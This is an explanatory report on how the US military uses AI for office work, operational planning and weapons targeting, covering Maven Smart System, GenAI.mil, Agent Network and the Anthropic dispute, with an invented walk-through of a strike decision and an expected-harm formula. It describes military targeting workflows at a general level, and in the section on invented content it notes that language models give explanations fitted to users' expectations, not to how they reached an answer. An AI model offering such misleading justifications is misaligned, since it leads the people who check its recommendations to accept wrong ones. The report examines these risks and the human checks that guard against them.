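# AI in military planning and weapons targeting: how the risks and safeguards differ from office use

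## What separates office use of AI from planning and targeting?

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) for office work, for planning operations and for choosing what to attack. Some of this software is fairly old, such as the programs that pick out vehicles in drone video. Generative AI is newer, and it writes text or computer code, or makes images, in response to requests in ordinary language. Most of the public record comes from the United States, where the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) has given commercial chatbots to more than a million staff. It has also put them on networks used for mission planning and weapons targeting.

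Suppose a headquarters uses one AI system to summarise a long maintenance report on a helicopter fleet, compare two routes for a night raid, and rank buildings in the order aircraft should strike them. In all three jobs, the system takes in text and produces text that may omit something important or contain something false. But people use the answers very differently. A mechanic who doubts the summary can open the report. A commander who accepts the comparison sends soldiers down one of the routes, and if the comparison omitted a missing bridge, they find out when they reach it. An officer who accepts the ranking passes the top buildings up for approval, and if nobody catches a mistake, civilians may die.

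The maintenance summary is an administrative use, a category that covers office work such as summaries, correspondence, procurement papers and reports. Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* gives OpenAI's own examples for the military version of ChatGPT, which include summarizing policy documents, drafting contracting papers and creating checklists. The comparison of routes is a planning use. Planning covers analyzing a mission, allocating forces, and drafting or comparing courses of action, the candidate plans from which a commander chooses. The ranked list of buildings is a targeting use. Targeting covers any use of AI to find, describe, rank or recommend people or objects to attack, or to match weapons to them.

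It is sensible to classify a use of AI by the decision it informs, because a task can move from office work into planning or targeting without any change in the software. If a planner reads a maintenance summary and counts on six helicopters when only four can fly, the summary has become part of the plan. Summarizing an intelligence report can look like office work, but it becomes part of targeting when the report concerns who lives in a building on a target list.

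### What the software is

The Pentagon defines AI very broadly, as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the audit office of the US Congress. Officials had counted 378 separate uses by February 2026. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* lists predictive maintenance, matching personnel to jobs, intelligence analysis and planning support together. In *Stop Saying “AI”*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) object to the single label because it covers many kinds of system, each with its own limits. Four of those kinds matter here.

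A large language model learns from large amounts of text to predict what text should come next. Further training steers it towards answering questions and following instructions. It builds an answer piece by piece, and nothing in that process guarantees that the answer is true. Vincent (2026), in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, describes the output of such models as "convincing but not always correct". Developers can reduce the problem by having the software first fetch relevant documents and give them to the model, a technique called retrieval-augmented generation. This helps most when a document contains the right answer, so it is much more useful for searching a maintenance manual than for judging, from week-old reports, who is inside a building tonight.

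An AI agent is a model that uses software tools to carry out a series of steps instead of only answering a question. Captain Ryan Hetrick, who leads a Pentagon task force on generative AI, described two agents in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. One cut a cyber task at the 101st Airborne Division from 100 hours to 15, and the other cut a reporting task from about 20 minutes to 90 seconds. People use the word "agent" loosely. In May 2026 the Pentagon said its main office platform had hundreds of thousands of agents, but in September an official complained to a reporter that the platform did not let them build any. Perhaps access differs between offices, or perhaps the Pentagon's count includes things as simple as a saved set of instructions.

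A decision support system is software that gathers data and offers information or recommendations to a person who makes the decision. The term describes a role, and a system in that role may contain maps, databases, a language model and other programs. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, focus on systems that analyse intelligence, recommend targets or present commanders with ranked courses of action. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes the wider view that almost any military problem involving a lot of mixed data and a repeated cycle of decisions could use one. Such a system may, for example, schedule fuel deliveries.

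Image-recognition software is the oldest of the four in American targeting. The Pentagon set up Maven, its flagship project, in 2017. According to GAO, the software detects and identifies objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Engineers train such a program on pictures whose objects people have labelled. Given a new picture, it typically returns boxes, each with a label and a score for how well the contents match. It cannot write a paragraph or compare two plans. Its mistakes are also simpler. It either misses an object or mislabels it, and testers can count both errors using pictures whose contents they already know. A language model can leave out a caveat, invent a source or give a bad reason for a correct answer, and counting right and wrong labels does not measure those errors.

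By 2026 the two technologies were working together. In *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, published in Scientific American that March, Lauren Kahn, a CSET researcher and former Pentagon official, said that Anthropic's language model, Claude, sat "on top" of existing software, behaved more like a chatbot than an agent, and had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. Ubiratã Online's *Pentagon encerra uso de ferramentas de IA da Anthropic*, a later Brazilian summary of a BBC report, cites former officials and contractors who said that analysts fed satellite images and drone footage into language models, both to identify targets and to write summaries for their superiors. This account is second-hand and its sources are anonymous, so it deserves less weight than Kahn's. If it is right, one model was doing something close to the first and third jobs of the imaginary morning,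 inside the same system.

### Unclassified and classified networks

The Pentagon separates its computer networks by how secret their contents are. NIPRNet, the unclassified network, connects to the internet. SIPRNet carries classified information and JWICS carries top-secret material, and both are cut off from outside networks, according to IBTimes UK's *Accenture Contractor Allegedly Linked Personal Claude AI Agent to Pentagon System*. Cloud services are graded on a similar scale of "Impact Levels". Level 5 is the highest authorisation for sensitive but unclassified data. Level 6 covers secret data, and Level 7 is a semi-official term for the most highly classified systems, according to Breaking Defense (2026).

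The military typically uses unclassified networks for administration and classified networks for more sensitive work, which can include mission planning or weapons targeting. On 11 February 2026, Jeans and Seetharaman of Reuters reported on the Pentagon's talks with AI companies, saying that most of the tools the companies were building for the military ran only on unclassified networks. The day before, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, had told technology executives at the White House that the military wanted their models on both. AI researchers warned that common chatbot errors, such as made-up but plausible information, could have deadly consequences on classified networks. The reporters could not establish how or when the Pentagon planned to deploy chatbots on those networks.

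Classification is a poor measure of the risk of using AI, though it is a fair rule of thumb for distinguishing targeting from office use, because armed forces keep target lists secret. A classification marking reflects the damage that would follow if the wrong person read the material, not the harm that would follow from a wrong answer. *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic* (Martin, 2026) explains that material is marked "secret" when its disclosure could seriously damage national security. A model may garble the minutes of a top-secret meeting and cause only annoyance, while an unclassified maintenance summary that omits a cracked rotor blade can lead to a helicopter crash.

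In practice, office work and military planning also overlap. When the Pentagon opened its classified networks to more companies in May 2026, it said the purpose was warfighting, intelligence and "enterprise operations", its term for running the organisation. Someone who drafts a secret budget paper with a chatbot is doing office work on a classified network. The Department of War also listed planning, along with policy, logistics and administration, among the unclassified tasks for its version of ChatGPT, though planning in that list may mean training schedules as easily as raids. Hetrick's task force builds tools on both the office platform and the Maven Smart System, the military's main AI decision support system for targeting.

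Classification markings are often wrong. ExecutiveGov's *Steve Feinberg Issues DOW Memo on AI Classification Pilot* reports that the department's deputy head complained in a memorandum of 5 October 2026 that outdated procedures lead to incorrect classifications. An Air Force notice two months earlier had mentioned high error rates and frequent overclassification. Markings with these problems would be a weak guide even to how secret the material is.

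The models' ability to combine information creates a further difficulty. Garrett Lee of the technology company Broadcom described a hypothetical case in MeriTalk. An organisation lets an AI system read maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness figures and deployment information, each suitably protected. Someone then asks which units will have trouble over the next 60 days. The answer is an assessment of military weakness that no single document contained. It would be useful to both an enemy and a military planner, even though it draws only on information used in ordinary office work. Lee sells security products, but intelligence agencies were worried that harmless details could together reveal a secret long before language models existed.

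### Which models run on which networks

Anthropic met the Pentagon's requirements for classified work in late 2024, according to Scientific American, a year before the department had a general office platform for AI. Language models in the American military therefore did not simply move from the office towards the battlefield. Until early 2026, Claude was the only large language model publicly known to run on the Pentagon's classified systems. Other contractors supplied it, under Anthropic's own usage policy. In 2026, more suppliers came in and the terms on which the military could use their models changed.

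The office platform, GenAI.mil, opened on 9 December 2025. *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (Department of War, 2025) announced Google's Gemini for Government as its first model, cleared up to Impact Level 5. An accompanying memo from Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth suggested using the platform to write documents and conduct research (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The Pentagon counted 1.3 million users after five months, and *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (Kelley, 2026) reported almost 1.7 million on 2 July.

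On 9 January 2026, one month after the launch, Hegseth issued a strategy to make the military an "AI-first" fighting force through seven priority projects (Department of War, 2026). One of them, GenAI.mil, is classed as enterprise work, and the department planned to offer it to three million personnel "at all classification levels". Another, Agent Network, is classed as warfighting. It is meant to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The kill chain is the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Hegseth ordered office, planning and targeting uses in the same document and on the same timetable, with first demonstrations due within six months.

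The same memorandum changed the conditions of use. Hegseth wanted troops to have new commercial models within 30 days of their public release. He told officials to remove "blockers" in several areas, including test and evaluation, the formal process of checking whether a system works as required. He also created a monthly board with power to waive any requirement not set by statute. He wrote that moving too slowly was a greater risk than "imperfect alignment", meaning models that do not quite do what their users intend. He also directed officials to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services within 180 days, by 8 July. A supplier's usage policy can forbid things that the law permits. Under the new wording the supplier gives up that power, and the law becomes the outer limit on what the military may do with the model.

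In February OpenAI agreed to supply ChatGPT for GenAI.mil and dropped many of its usual restrictions, though it said the deal covered only unclassified use. In the middle of that month, Claude was on the classified networks, while ChatGPT, Gemini and xAI's Grok were in unclassified settings, according to Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026). Anthropic then refused to drop two of its restrictions, and by early March the Pentagon had formally declared the company a supply-chain risk. OpenAI announced an agreement for classified networks within hours. But on 17 March the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month even to begin replacing the Anthropic products then in use in operations in Iran, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

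Access widened in May, when the Department of War's *The War Department Announces Agreements with Leading AI Companies to Deploy Capabilities* named eight companies whose products could run at Impact Levels 6 and 7 for "lawful operational use": SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, NVIDIA, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. On 31 August, ChatGPT and Grok joined Gemini on GenAI.mil, again at Level 5. From then on, military staff could find models from the same few companies on both classified and unclassified systems, although the versions and deployment methods differ.

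Michael said that by September about 90% of the classified work that had relied on Anthropic had moved to other suppliers, and that the Maven work had moved months earlier. He told reporters, including Vincent (2026) in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, that Maven's users liked the newer versions of ChatGPT and found Grok faster. In October, a spokesperson confirmed that the department had stopped using all Anthropic products (MeriTalk, *DOD Halts Use of Anthropic AI*). Some supplier limits survive in the new contracts. OpenAI says its limits rule out using its technology to direct autonomous weapons or to make "high-stakes automated decisions" (Broadband Breakfast, *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). On its face, neither phrase would prevent an analyst from asking a model to rank buildings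 for an officer who then decides. The Pentagon's published totals of users, prompts and agents do not show how much of the work is planning or targeting.

### Three legal duties in an attack

People who use an AI's answer in deciding to attack are bound by the laws of war, also called international humanitarian law. The principle of distinction requires them to aim only at combatants and military objectives, and never at civilian objects or at civilians who are taking no direct part in the fighting. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated. Precautions in attack require those who plan or decide on a strike to do everything feasible to verify the target and to avoid, or at least minimize, civilian harm.

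## How does AI work inside a planning staff or targeting cell?

The planning staff works out how to carry out a mission. The targeting cell finds possible targets, checks them and sends them up for approval. Before anyone can verify a target, a headquarters has to gather what its people already know about it, which may be spread across drone video, intercepted radio calls and a spreadsheet on one officer's laptop. Much of the software both groups use moves data, keeps lists current and fills in forms. A smaller part interprets the data or proposes what to do with it.

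### The six functions

*Beyond Targeting*, a 2026 CSET paper by Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, divides the work of a decision support system into six functions: ingest, generate, enable, automate, share and interface.

Ingesting data means taking it in and linking the pieces that concern the same thing. The data can include sensor reports, imagery, weather, supply figures and social media posts. In the linking step, called data fusion, the software compares details such as times, places and names. When a photograph, a radar track and an intercepted call seem to match, it files them under one entry. If the match is wrong, the analyst may see one entry that mixes information about two different buildings.

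Generating means producing information for a particular person's job, whether a plain report or a recommendation. An air defender gets a list of aircraft that might be a threat and the units that could intercept them. A logistics planner gets a list of the units most likely to run out of ammunition. An officer coordinating artillery and missiles for a corps gets likely threats, their priority and a suggestion of who should fire.

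The enable function lets users build their own screens, charts and workflows. This carries a risk, because a unit can then decide whether two checks happen one after the other or at the same time.

Automation mostly begins after a decision. Once a person approves a target, Maven sends its details and the orders to fire to artillery units. Sharing gives other authorised users the same picture, with parts removed for people who lack the clearance. Interfacing connects the system directly to older military software, so nobody has to retype coordinates. The Army's version of Maven, for example, exchanges data with the program that controls artillery fire. Kahn was describing the language model when she said that Claude had no connection to anything that could fire a weapon. The platform around the model does pass orders to the units that fire, after a person approves them. Removing the retyping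 step is good because retyping causes errors, but that step also made somebody look at the coordinates.

The same functions also serve planners who don't work with target lists. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe how the Army keeps its guns supplied with ammunition. Units report what they have and what they expect to need for up to 72 hours, but these reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. Staff then work out the order and the deliveries by voice, email and chat. They propose adding this work to Maven, which already holds the planned targets and so could forecast how much ammunition the guns will use and keep a draft order ready. Routing software could plan the truck routes. A commander would still decide when to send the order.

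All of this depends on data about stock levels, vehicle repairs and staff qualifications, which units often treat as local administrative data. The paper argues that such data is now "warfighting information" and that obtaining it is a bigger obstacle than writing the software.

### The 72-hour air tasking cycle

An air tasking order tells aircrews which missions to fly over a 24-hour period. American staffs start work on each one 72 hours before it takes effect, following a timetable that dates from the Vietnam War. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco propose a decision support system for most of this cycle. No such system exists yet, although the Air Force has separate tools, some of them using AI, for parts of the job.

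In the first stage, from 72 to 60 hours before execution, staff set objectives and turn the commander's guidance into a directive for the air campaign. The proposal does not cover this stage because the work is mainly strategic planning. People decide what the campaign should achieve and what matters most, and every later ranking of targets depends on those choices.

Target development runs from 60 to 36 hours. Image recognition can find candidate objects and data fusion can collect the reports about them, while people decide what to nominate for the target list and in what order of priority. Staff have recently coordinated most of this work in Excel and PowerPoint. Secrecy rules and poor communications often force different commands to keep separate copies, which then stop matching. If new information moves a building from the target list to the no-strike list, which records places that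 forces must not attack, an officer working from yesterday's copy may still send an aircraft. A shared database would prevent that mistake without machine learning.

The next stage, from 48 to 18 hours, has two parts. The first is weaponeering, or choosing the weapon for each target. The choice depends on the purpose of the strike. Closing a building for a while, making it permanently unusable and destroying what is inside may each call for a different weapon or number of weapons. The paper judges AI unlikely to make this choice reliably and leaves it to experienced people, but software can still gather the facts they need. In the paper's example, a target requires four long-range missiles, and a squadron has two aircraft that can carry two each and two pilots to fly them. Unless the database also shows whether the pilots are qualified to use that missile, somebody has to call the squadron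 and ask.

The second part is allocation, which means sharing out the aircraft, crews, escorts and refuelling tankers among the missions. A scheduling algorithm can do this by searching for a timetable that obeys every rule, for instance that no aircraft is in two places at once or runs out of fuel. It ranks timetables higher if they reach more of the important targets. Delivery companies such as FedEx and UPS solve similar scheduling problems every day, though they don't have to judge whether a target is lawful. According to the paper, allocation now takes 12 to 18 hours and should take only a few with the algorithm, including human review. Late changes should also become easier, because a computer can work through all the consequences of pulling one aircraft off its mission. People still have to decide which missions to drop when there are too few aircraft.

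Staff write the order itself between 18 and 12 hours before execution. Most of it is call signs, radio frequencies, refuelling times and coordinates in a rigid format, and software already fills these in. The accompanying special instructions are often ordinary English prose, so a language model could help draft them. It could also prepare versions for allied forces with the secrets removed. People review and approve the documents.

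During execution, existing tools show commanders where everything is, and people adapt the plan to events. A separate process handles unexpected targets, but only a few aircraft stand by for it. During and after the strikes, analysts assess whether each one achieved its purpose, and their findings feed into the next target list. Maven already supports this assessment work, and language models could help analysts read pilots' reports faster.

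The proposed system would speed up steps that take up 60 of the 72 hours. One author saw the existing delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when targets that had suddenly become urgent had to wait three or four days. The CSET account follows the documents rather than the people, and it leaves out the lawyer. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), drawing on the journalist Shashank Joshi, describes a lawyer who tells the commander about the consequences of various strikes.

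### Maven Smart System

People use "Maven" for both the wider Project Maven, which includes the image-recognition models, and Maven Smart System, Palantir's platform for displaying those models' results alongside other information. The fullest public description is *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from CSIS, a Washington research institute. In 2024, the version at Central Command, the headquarters for American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources.

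The user sees a map. When an image-recognition model finds a possible target in drone or satellite video, a yellow box appears around it, and a person can confirm or reject the label. In the Pentagon's public demonstrations, the user then selects the target, and an algorithm proposes and ranks nearby aircraft or other weapons. The user can compare their distance, fuel needs and time to strike. The user then picks one, orders the strike and watches the result, all on the same platform. Cameron Stanley said that staff used to do this in eight or nine systems and moved the information between them by hand.

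This is compatible with CSET's view that weaponeering should stay with people, because the two tasks are different. A program can calculate flight time and fuel, and an officer can check the results. Weaponeering takes more than calculation because it involves deciding how much of a building to destroy and judging what that would do to the house next door.

CSIS says that Maven can speed up targeting decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality", but gives no error rates to support this. The few public figures are old. *Maven a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports tests in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The training images came mostly from deserts, and the system did worse elsewhere. Developers have had time to improve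 the models since then, so these figures are a poor guide to Maven's current accuracy, but they do show why it matters that a person confirms the label.

The Maven Smart System has spread quickly since May 2025, when it had more than 20,000 users. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reported over 100,000 in September 2026. In October the Marine Corps opened accounts to personnel at every level of the commands it listed, according to *Marine Corps expands Maven Smart System to all echelons* (The Vanguard USA). *Poland picks Palantir’s Maven to power military decision-making with AI* (Adamowski, 2026) reported that Poland signed a contract for the software in November. Many users probably never work on targeting, because the platform also holds troop records and supply data, so the user count is a poor measure of how much targeting goes on.

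### What the figure of 20 people and 2,000 compares

The best-known claim about Maven, that it lets 20 people do the work of 2,000, comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study of how the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps helped to develop the system. The corps, a headquarters that deploys at short notice, refined Maven in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon, which began with basic simulations and progressed to firing live rounds at practice targets. Probasco wrote that the corps, using Maven, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The corps had about 20 people in its cell, while the earlier cell had the benefit of more than 2,000 staff.

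This evidence is weaker than it sounds. It compares a war with an exercise, in which no civilians live in the targets. Probasco does not say whether "performance" means the number of targets handled in an hour, the time spent on each, or something else, and gives no figure for how many targets either group got wrong. The head counts may not cover the same jobs, since at least 21 companies helped to build the software and their engineers worked alongside the soldiers. Satellites and computer networks also improved in the two decades between the invasion and the exercises. The research team watched one development exercise and otherwise relied heavily on anonymous interviews with people from the corps, the Pentagon and the contractors, many of whom had reason to be proud of the result.

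Later writers are more confident. In 2026, Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco wrote that 20 people in 2022 had "accomplished" targeting work that once needed 2,000, and they hoped for similar gains elsewhere. CSIS makes the same comparison about exercises in 2023 and 2024.

A large reduction in staff is still believable. Drew Cukor, the first head of Project Maven, told an interviewer that analysts used to spend about 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. If software did all of the collecting, 60 people could do the analysis that once took 2,000. Cukor's split is an offhand estimate, but it suggests that most of the reduction could come from data fusion, without software that judges targets better than people do. Getting from 60 people down to 20 would require faster analysis too.

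Army leaders want to go further and make 1,000 decisions in an hour, each one choosing or dismissing a target. If 20 people split this work and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds of one person's time.

### Asking a language model to rank targets

The ranking algorithm in Maven compares weapons. An officer could also give a language model a list of possible targets and ask which to strike first, given where the aircraft are. *A military chatbot can create battle plans*, another DeepLearning.AI article, describes an early Palantir demonstration of this approach from 2023. The user confirms that an enemy tank is present and asks a chatbot for three courses of action. It suggests sending a fighter jet, using long-range artillery or deploying infantry with shoulder-launched missiles. The user sends the options to the commander, who chooses the infantry, and the system writes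 a battle plan with a route to the tank. CSIS notes that the demonstration illustrated capabilities Palantir was still planning.

Accounts of what the military did with Claude disagree. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, commanders could use Claude and Maven together to list targets by type, such as radar stations or missile batteries, and rank them by strategic importance. Defense One reported that Claude did not directly recommend targets but helped the other parts of Maven work together, like a sophisticated interface. A source quoted in CBS News' *How the military is using AI in war* said that Claude's main task was to sift and summarise intelligence reports, and that people still directed the targeting.

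These accounts may all be accurate, because a system can produce a ranking that its language model did not work out. Suppose officers have already given every target a priority number. When an officer types "show me the most important radar stations", the model turns the request into a database search, and the database sorts the results by that number. The officers who chose the numbers made the judgement of importance, and anyone can quickly check the sorting. If the model instead reads the file on each target and writes its own order, the officer still sees a numbered list, but the model has made the judgement. No fixed formula then weighs one consideration against another, and the reasons the model gives are more text that it has generated.

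An Anthropic official said the company had not validated that Claude could reliably compile target lists and had no way of knowing how the military was using the model, according to Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026). Other companies' models have since replaced Claude, and validating one model would not show that another is reliable.

According to CSIS, a former technology chief for Maven said that language models can also take in thousands of image detections, find patterns over time and help analysts to interpret an enemy's intentions. CSIS also cites an anonymous official who said the models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from image recognition, though both figures measure only speed.

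### Agents that offer options

On 25 June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, the warfighting project in Hegseth's January strategy. The Department of War's announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and turn what they find into options for commanders "within seconds". With a chatbot, by contrast, a person decides what to ask and when. Palantir and a smaller company called Lumbra are the named suppliers. The first uses will include "predictive targeting", according to MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management*, which might mean forecasting where a mobile missile launcher will go next.

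The announcement also says that Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets". That is true if "select" means making the final choice. But an agent that goes through thousands of reports and shows a commander three possible targets has already selected those three, and the commander does not see the ones it left out.

Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* reports two doubts about the project. The first comes from Vishal Sikka, a former head of the software company SAP. He argues from a theorem about computation that some tasks are too complex for a language model, because it does a limited amount of calculation for each piece of text it produces, and that it will make things up on those tasks. This objection is weaker against agents than against a model that answers in one go, because an agent can write out many intermediate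 steps and hand the hard calculation to another program, such as the scheduling algorithm in the air tasking cycle. However, more calculation cannot show whether a family has moved into a building since the last report.

The second doubt is about supervision. An intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network said that many Defense Department offices are starting to use agents and that tracking each agent's performance is a major challenge. Defense One adds that governing all the agents will be nearly impossible. Agent Network is supposed to help by offering agents through a common network so that units do not each build their own.

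The two CSET authors would instead give language models narrow jobs, such as removing secrets from a document before an ally reads it, and leave scheduling to conventional algorithms. They reject a "massive, likely-to-hallucinate agentic LLM" that does everything. In *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, Jensen is more hopeful about agents in planning staffs, though he too wants people to verify their recommendations. The Pentagon's AI office, which leads Agent Network, paid for his study.

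### One building, from first image to strike order

The example below is invented. Staff at a headquarters are searching for places where an enemy stores rockets, and they take an interest in a two-storey building on the edge of a town.

| Step | AI or software output | Human decision | Record kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. First image | Image recognition marks two trucks beside the building, with scores of 0.91 and 0.64 | An analyst confirms one truck and rejects the other, which is a shipping container | Image, time, model version, scores and correction |
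| 2. Data fusion | Software links the building to earlier images, an intercepted call about rockets and a map entry that reads "warehouse" | The analyst decides whether the call really concerns this building | Each source, its date and the reason for the match |
| 3. Summary | A language model writes that a truck came on three nights, that a caller mentioned rockets and that the map shows a warehouse | The analyst compares the text with the sources and corrects it | Request, documents used, draft and edits |
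| 4. Target nomination | The model adds "probable rocket store, recommend nomination" | A targeting officer decides whether the evidence is good enough and checks the no-strike list | Nomination, reasons and version of the no-strike list |
| 5. Ranking | The model places the building third out of 40 | Senior officers set the final order | Criteria, the model's list, the final list and reasons for changes |
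| 6. Choice of weapon | Software lists the weapons and aircraft available | A specialist chooses the weapon and estimates the damage nearby, and a lawyer advises the commander | Choice, damage estimate and legal advice |
| 7. Schedule | A scheduling algorithm assigns two aircraft, a tanker and a time | A planner accepts or changes the timetable | Inputs, rules and changes |
| 8. Strike order | Software fills in call signs, frequencies and coordinates | The commander approves, delays or rejects the strike | Order, time of approval and the information the commander saw |

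Step 4 goes beyond summarising the reports, which is all step 3 does. An analyst can check the sentence about the truck by opening three images. "Probable rocket store" is an inference that goes beyond any one document, and "recommend nomination" tells the officer what to do. An analyst who asks for a summary of the reports gets step 3. If the analyst also asks how important the building is, the answer includes most of step 4.

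A summary can also influence the decision without recommending anything. Suppose the file also contains a town council notice that a clinic has rented the ground floor, and the model leaves it out of the summary. Everything in the summary still matches its sources, but the targeting officer reads a stronger case for attack than the file supports, and the ranking in step 5 starts from the same text. A reviewer could catch the omission by comparing the summary with the record from step 3, which lists the notice. If the software failed to link the notice to the building in step 2, the record will not list it either, and somebody will have to search for the address again to find it.

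## Why does the same error cost more in targeting?

Suppose a supply officer wants to rent storage space and reads an AI summary of the file on the invented building above, but the summary omits the council notice about the clinic. The officer phones the owner, learns that a clinic occupies the ground floor, and looks elsewhere, so the omission has wasted one phone call. A targeting officer who reads the same summary cannot phone the owner, and may learn about the clinic only after a bomb has hit it.

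### Six differences between the three uses

The table compares typical cases, and there are exceptions in both directions. An office error in a medical record can kill a patient, and a bomb aimed at the wrong place may land in an empty field.

| Property | Administrative use | Planning use | Targeting use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity of harm | Mostly lost time or money | A failed mission, lost equipment or deaths among a force's own troops | Deaths of civilians or friendly troops, or a real threat left alone |
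| Reversibility | Staff can usually correct the document | Commanders can change the plan until forces are committed | Nobody can undo a strike |
| Time to check | Often days or weeks | Hours or days | Days for a planned strike, sometimes minutes for an urgent one |
| Whether anyone learns the truth | Usually, when somebody relies on the document | Partly, because nobody sees how the rejected plans would have gone | Often not, because the strike destroys evidence in a place the attacker cannot visit |
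| Enemy deception | Occasional, mainly through hacking | Common, because enemies hide their forces and intentions | Constant, because a target that fools the system survives |
| Repeated errors | One flaw can affect thousands of documents | One wrong assumption can affect every course of action | One wrong label can affect every similar building |

Armed forces can correct only the errors they find out about. If a clerk orders 40 tyres instead of 400, the mechanics complain and the clerk fixes the form. After an air strike, drone video may show that a building collapsed without showing who was inside, and the survivors may have no way to reach the force that attacked them. Analysts may then wrongly record the building as a destroyed rocket store, which makes the targeting software look more accurate than it is. If engineers use that record as training data, they will train the next version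 to repeat the mistake.

The three uses differ least in how errors repeat. A tired analyst's mistakes affect the files that analyst handles, while a flaw in a model can appear in every headquarters that uses it. Emil Michael told reporters, including Vincent, that the Pentagon had made a mistake by relying on a single model for classified work. He worried that the model might fall behind its competitors, but having several models also helps with repeated errors. It helps most if staff put the same question to two models and compare the answers. Giving different models to different offices only limits how far each flaw spreads.

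### A simple model of expected harm

A short formula shows how volume, accuracy and checking combine:

Expected harm = N × e × (1 − c) × L

N is the number of outputs, e is the share with an error, c is the share of those errors that reviewers catch, and L is the average loss from each error they miss. All figures in the examples below are invented.

Suppose an AI system produces 1,000 outputs and 1% of them are wrong. If reviewers catch 80% of the ten errors, they miss two. If they catch only half, they miss five. When each missed error wastes an hour of a clerk's time, two missed errors waste two hours. When each one sends a bomb into a house and kills the five people inside, ten people die. The error rate and the number of missed errors are the same in both cases, and only the harm from each missed error differs.

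More accurate software can still increase the total harm. If an upgrade halves the error rate to 0.5% but speeds up the work so much that the headquarters produces 4,000 outputs, 20 will be wrong. Reviewers who still catch 80% of errors will miss four instead of two, doubling the harm. To get back to two, they would have to catch 90% while reading four times as many outputs. At the original 1% error rate and 80% catch rate, the Army's goal of 1,000 targeting decisions an hour would mean two missed errors every hour, though some would be real targets wrongly dismissed.

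The formula treats its terms as independent, but in practice they affect each other. Reviewers with more to read have less time for each item, so c tends to fall as N rises. The value of c may also fall as the software improves, because people who rarely see a mistake may stop looking for one, which is a form of automation bias.

The formula also gives only an average. Suppose all ten errors have one cause, such as software that labels every walled compound with a generator as a command post. A reviewer will then catch either all ten or none, depending on whether they notice the pattern. If the chance of noticing is 80%, the average is still two missed errors, but one time in five all ten get through. Many commanders would fear that more than missing two errors every time.

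The formula also leaves out benefits, so it cannot show whether the correct outputs saved lives. Nobody can work out c from war records, because they do not include the errors that everyone missed. Estimating c takes test cases with known answers, and many of them if errors are rare.

Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco list six operational risks of decision support systems, and each one affects the formula. Data failures and AI failures raise the error rate. The other four mostly reduce the share of errors that people catch:

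- Staff who leave more of the thinking to software may think less critically.
- They may trust a computer's answer over their own judgement.
- They may stop cross-checking because they assume the system has already done it.
- Leaders impressed by the system's speed may cut the time and people available for difficult judgements, which also leaves the force less able to cope if the system breaks down.

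The evidence for the loss of critical thinking is a correlation between heavy reliance on AI tools and lower test scores. That correlation may exist partly because people who think less critically rely more on AI.

Changing the model can also lower c. Each AI model fails in its own ways, as Scientific American pointed out when the Pentagon was preparing to remove Claude. An analyst who has spent months learning to spot Claude's mistakes may not recognise those of ChatGPT or Grok, even if the new model makes fewer.

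### Invented content

Language models can make up reasons as well as facts. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) warned that a model's justification for a recommendation tends to fit what the user expects and may not reflect how the model reached its answer. They cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Asking a model to explain its recommendation is therefore a poor way to check it.

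An invented document is fairly easy to catch, in an office or a targeting cell, because somebody can search for it and find nothing. An invented connection between real things is harder to catch. If a model wrongly writes that a caller was talking about a particular building, the analyst has to listen to the call to discover that the caller never mentioned an address. An office worker with a similar doubt can usually ask the person who wrote the document.

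### Stale and unrepresentative data

Software tends to fail in conditions unlike those in its training data. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a program that finds flooded buildings in pictures taken from above. A program trained on pictures of Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape looks different. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco describe a program that learned to recognise tanks in European or winter scenes and then has to find them in a desert. A program trained on sharp images may also do badly if the only pictures available in combat are blurred.

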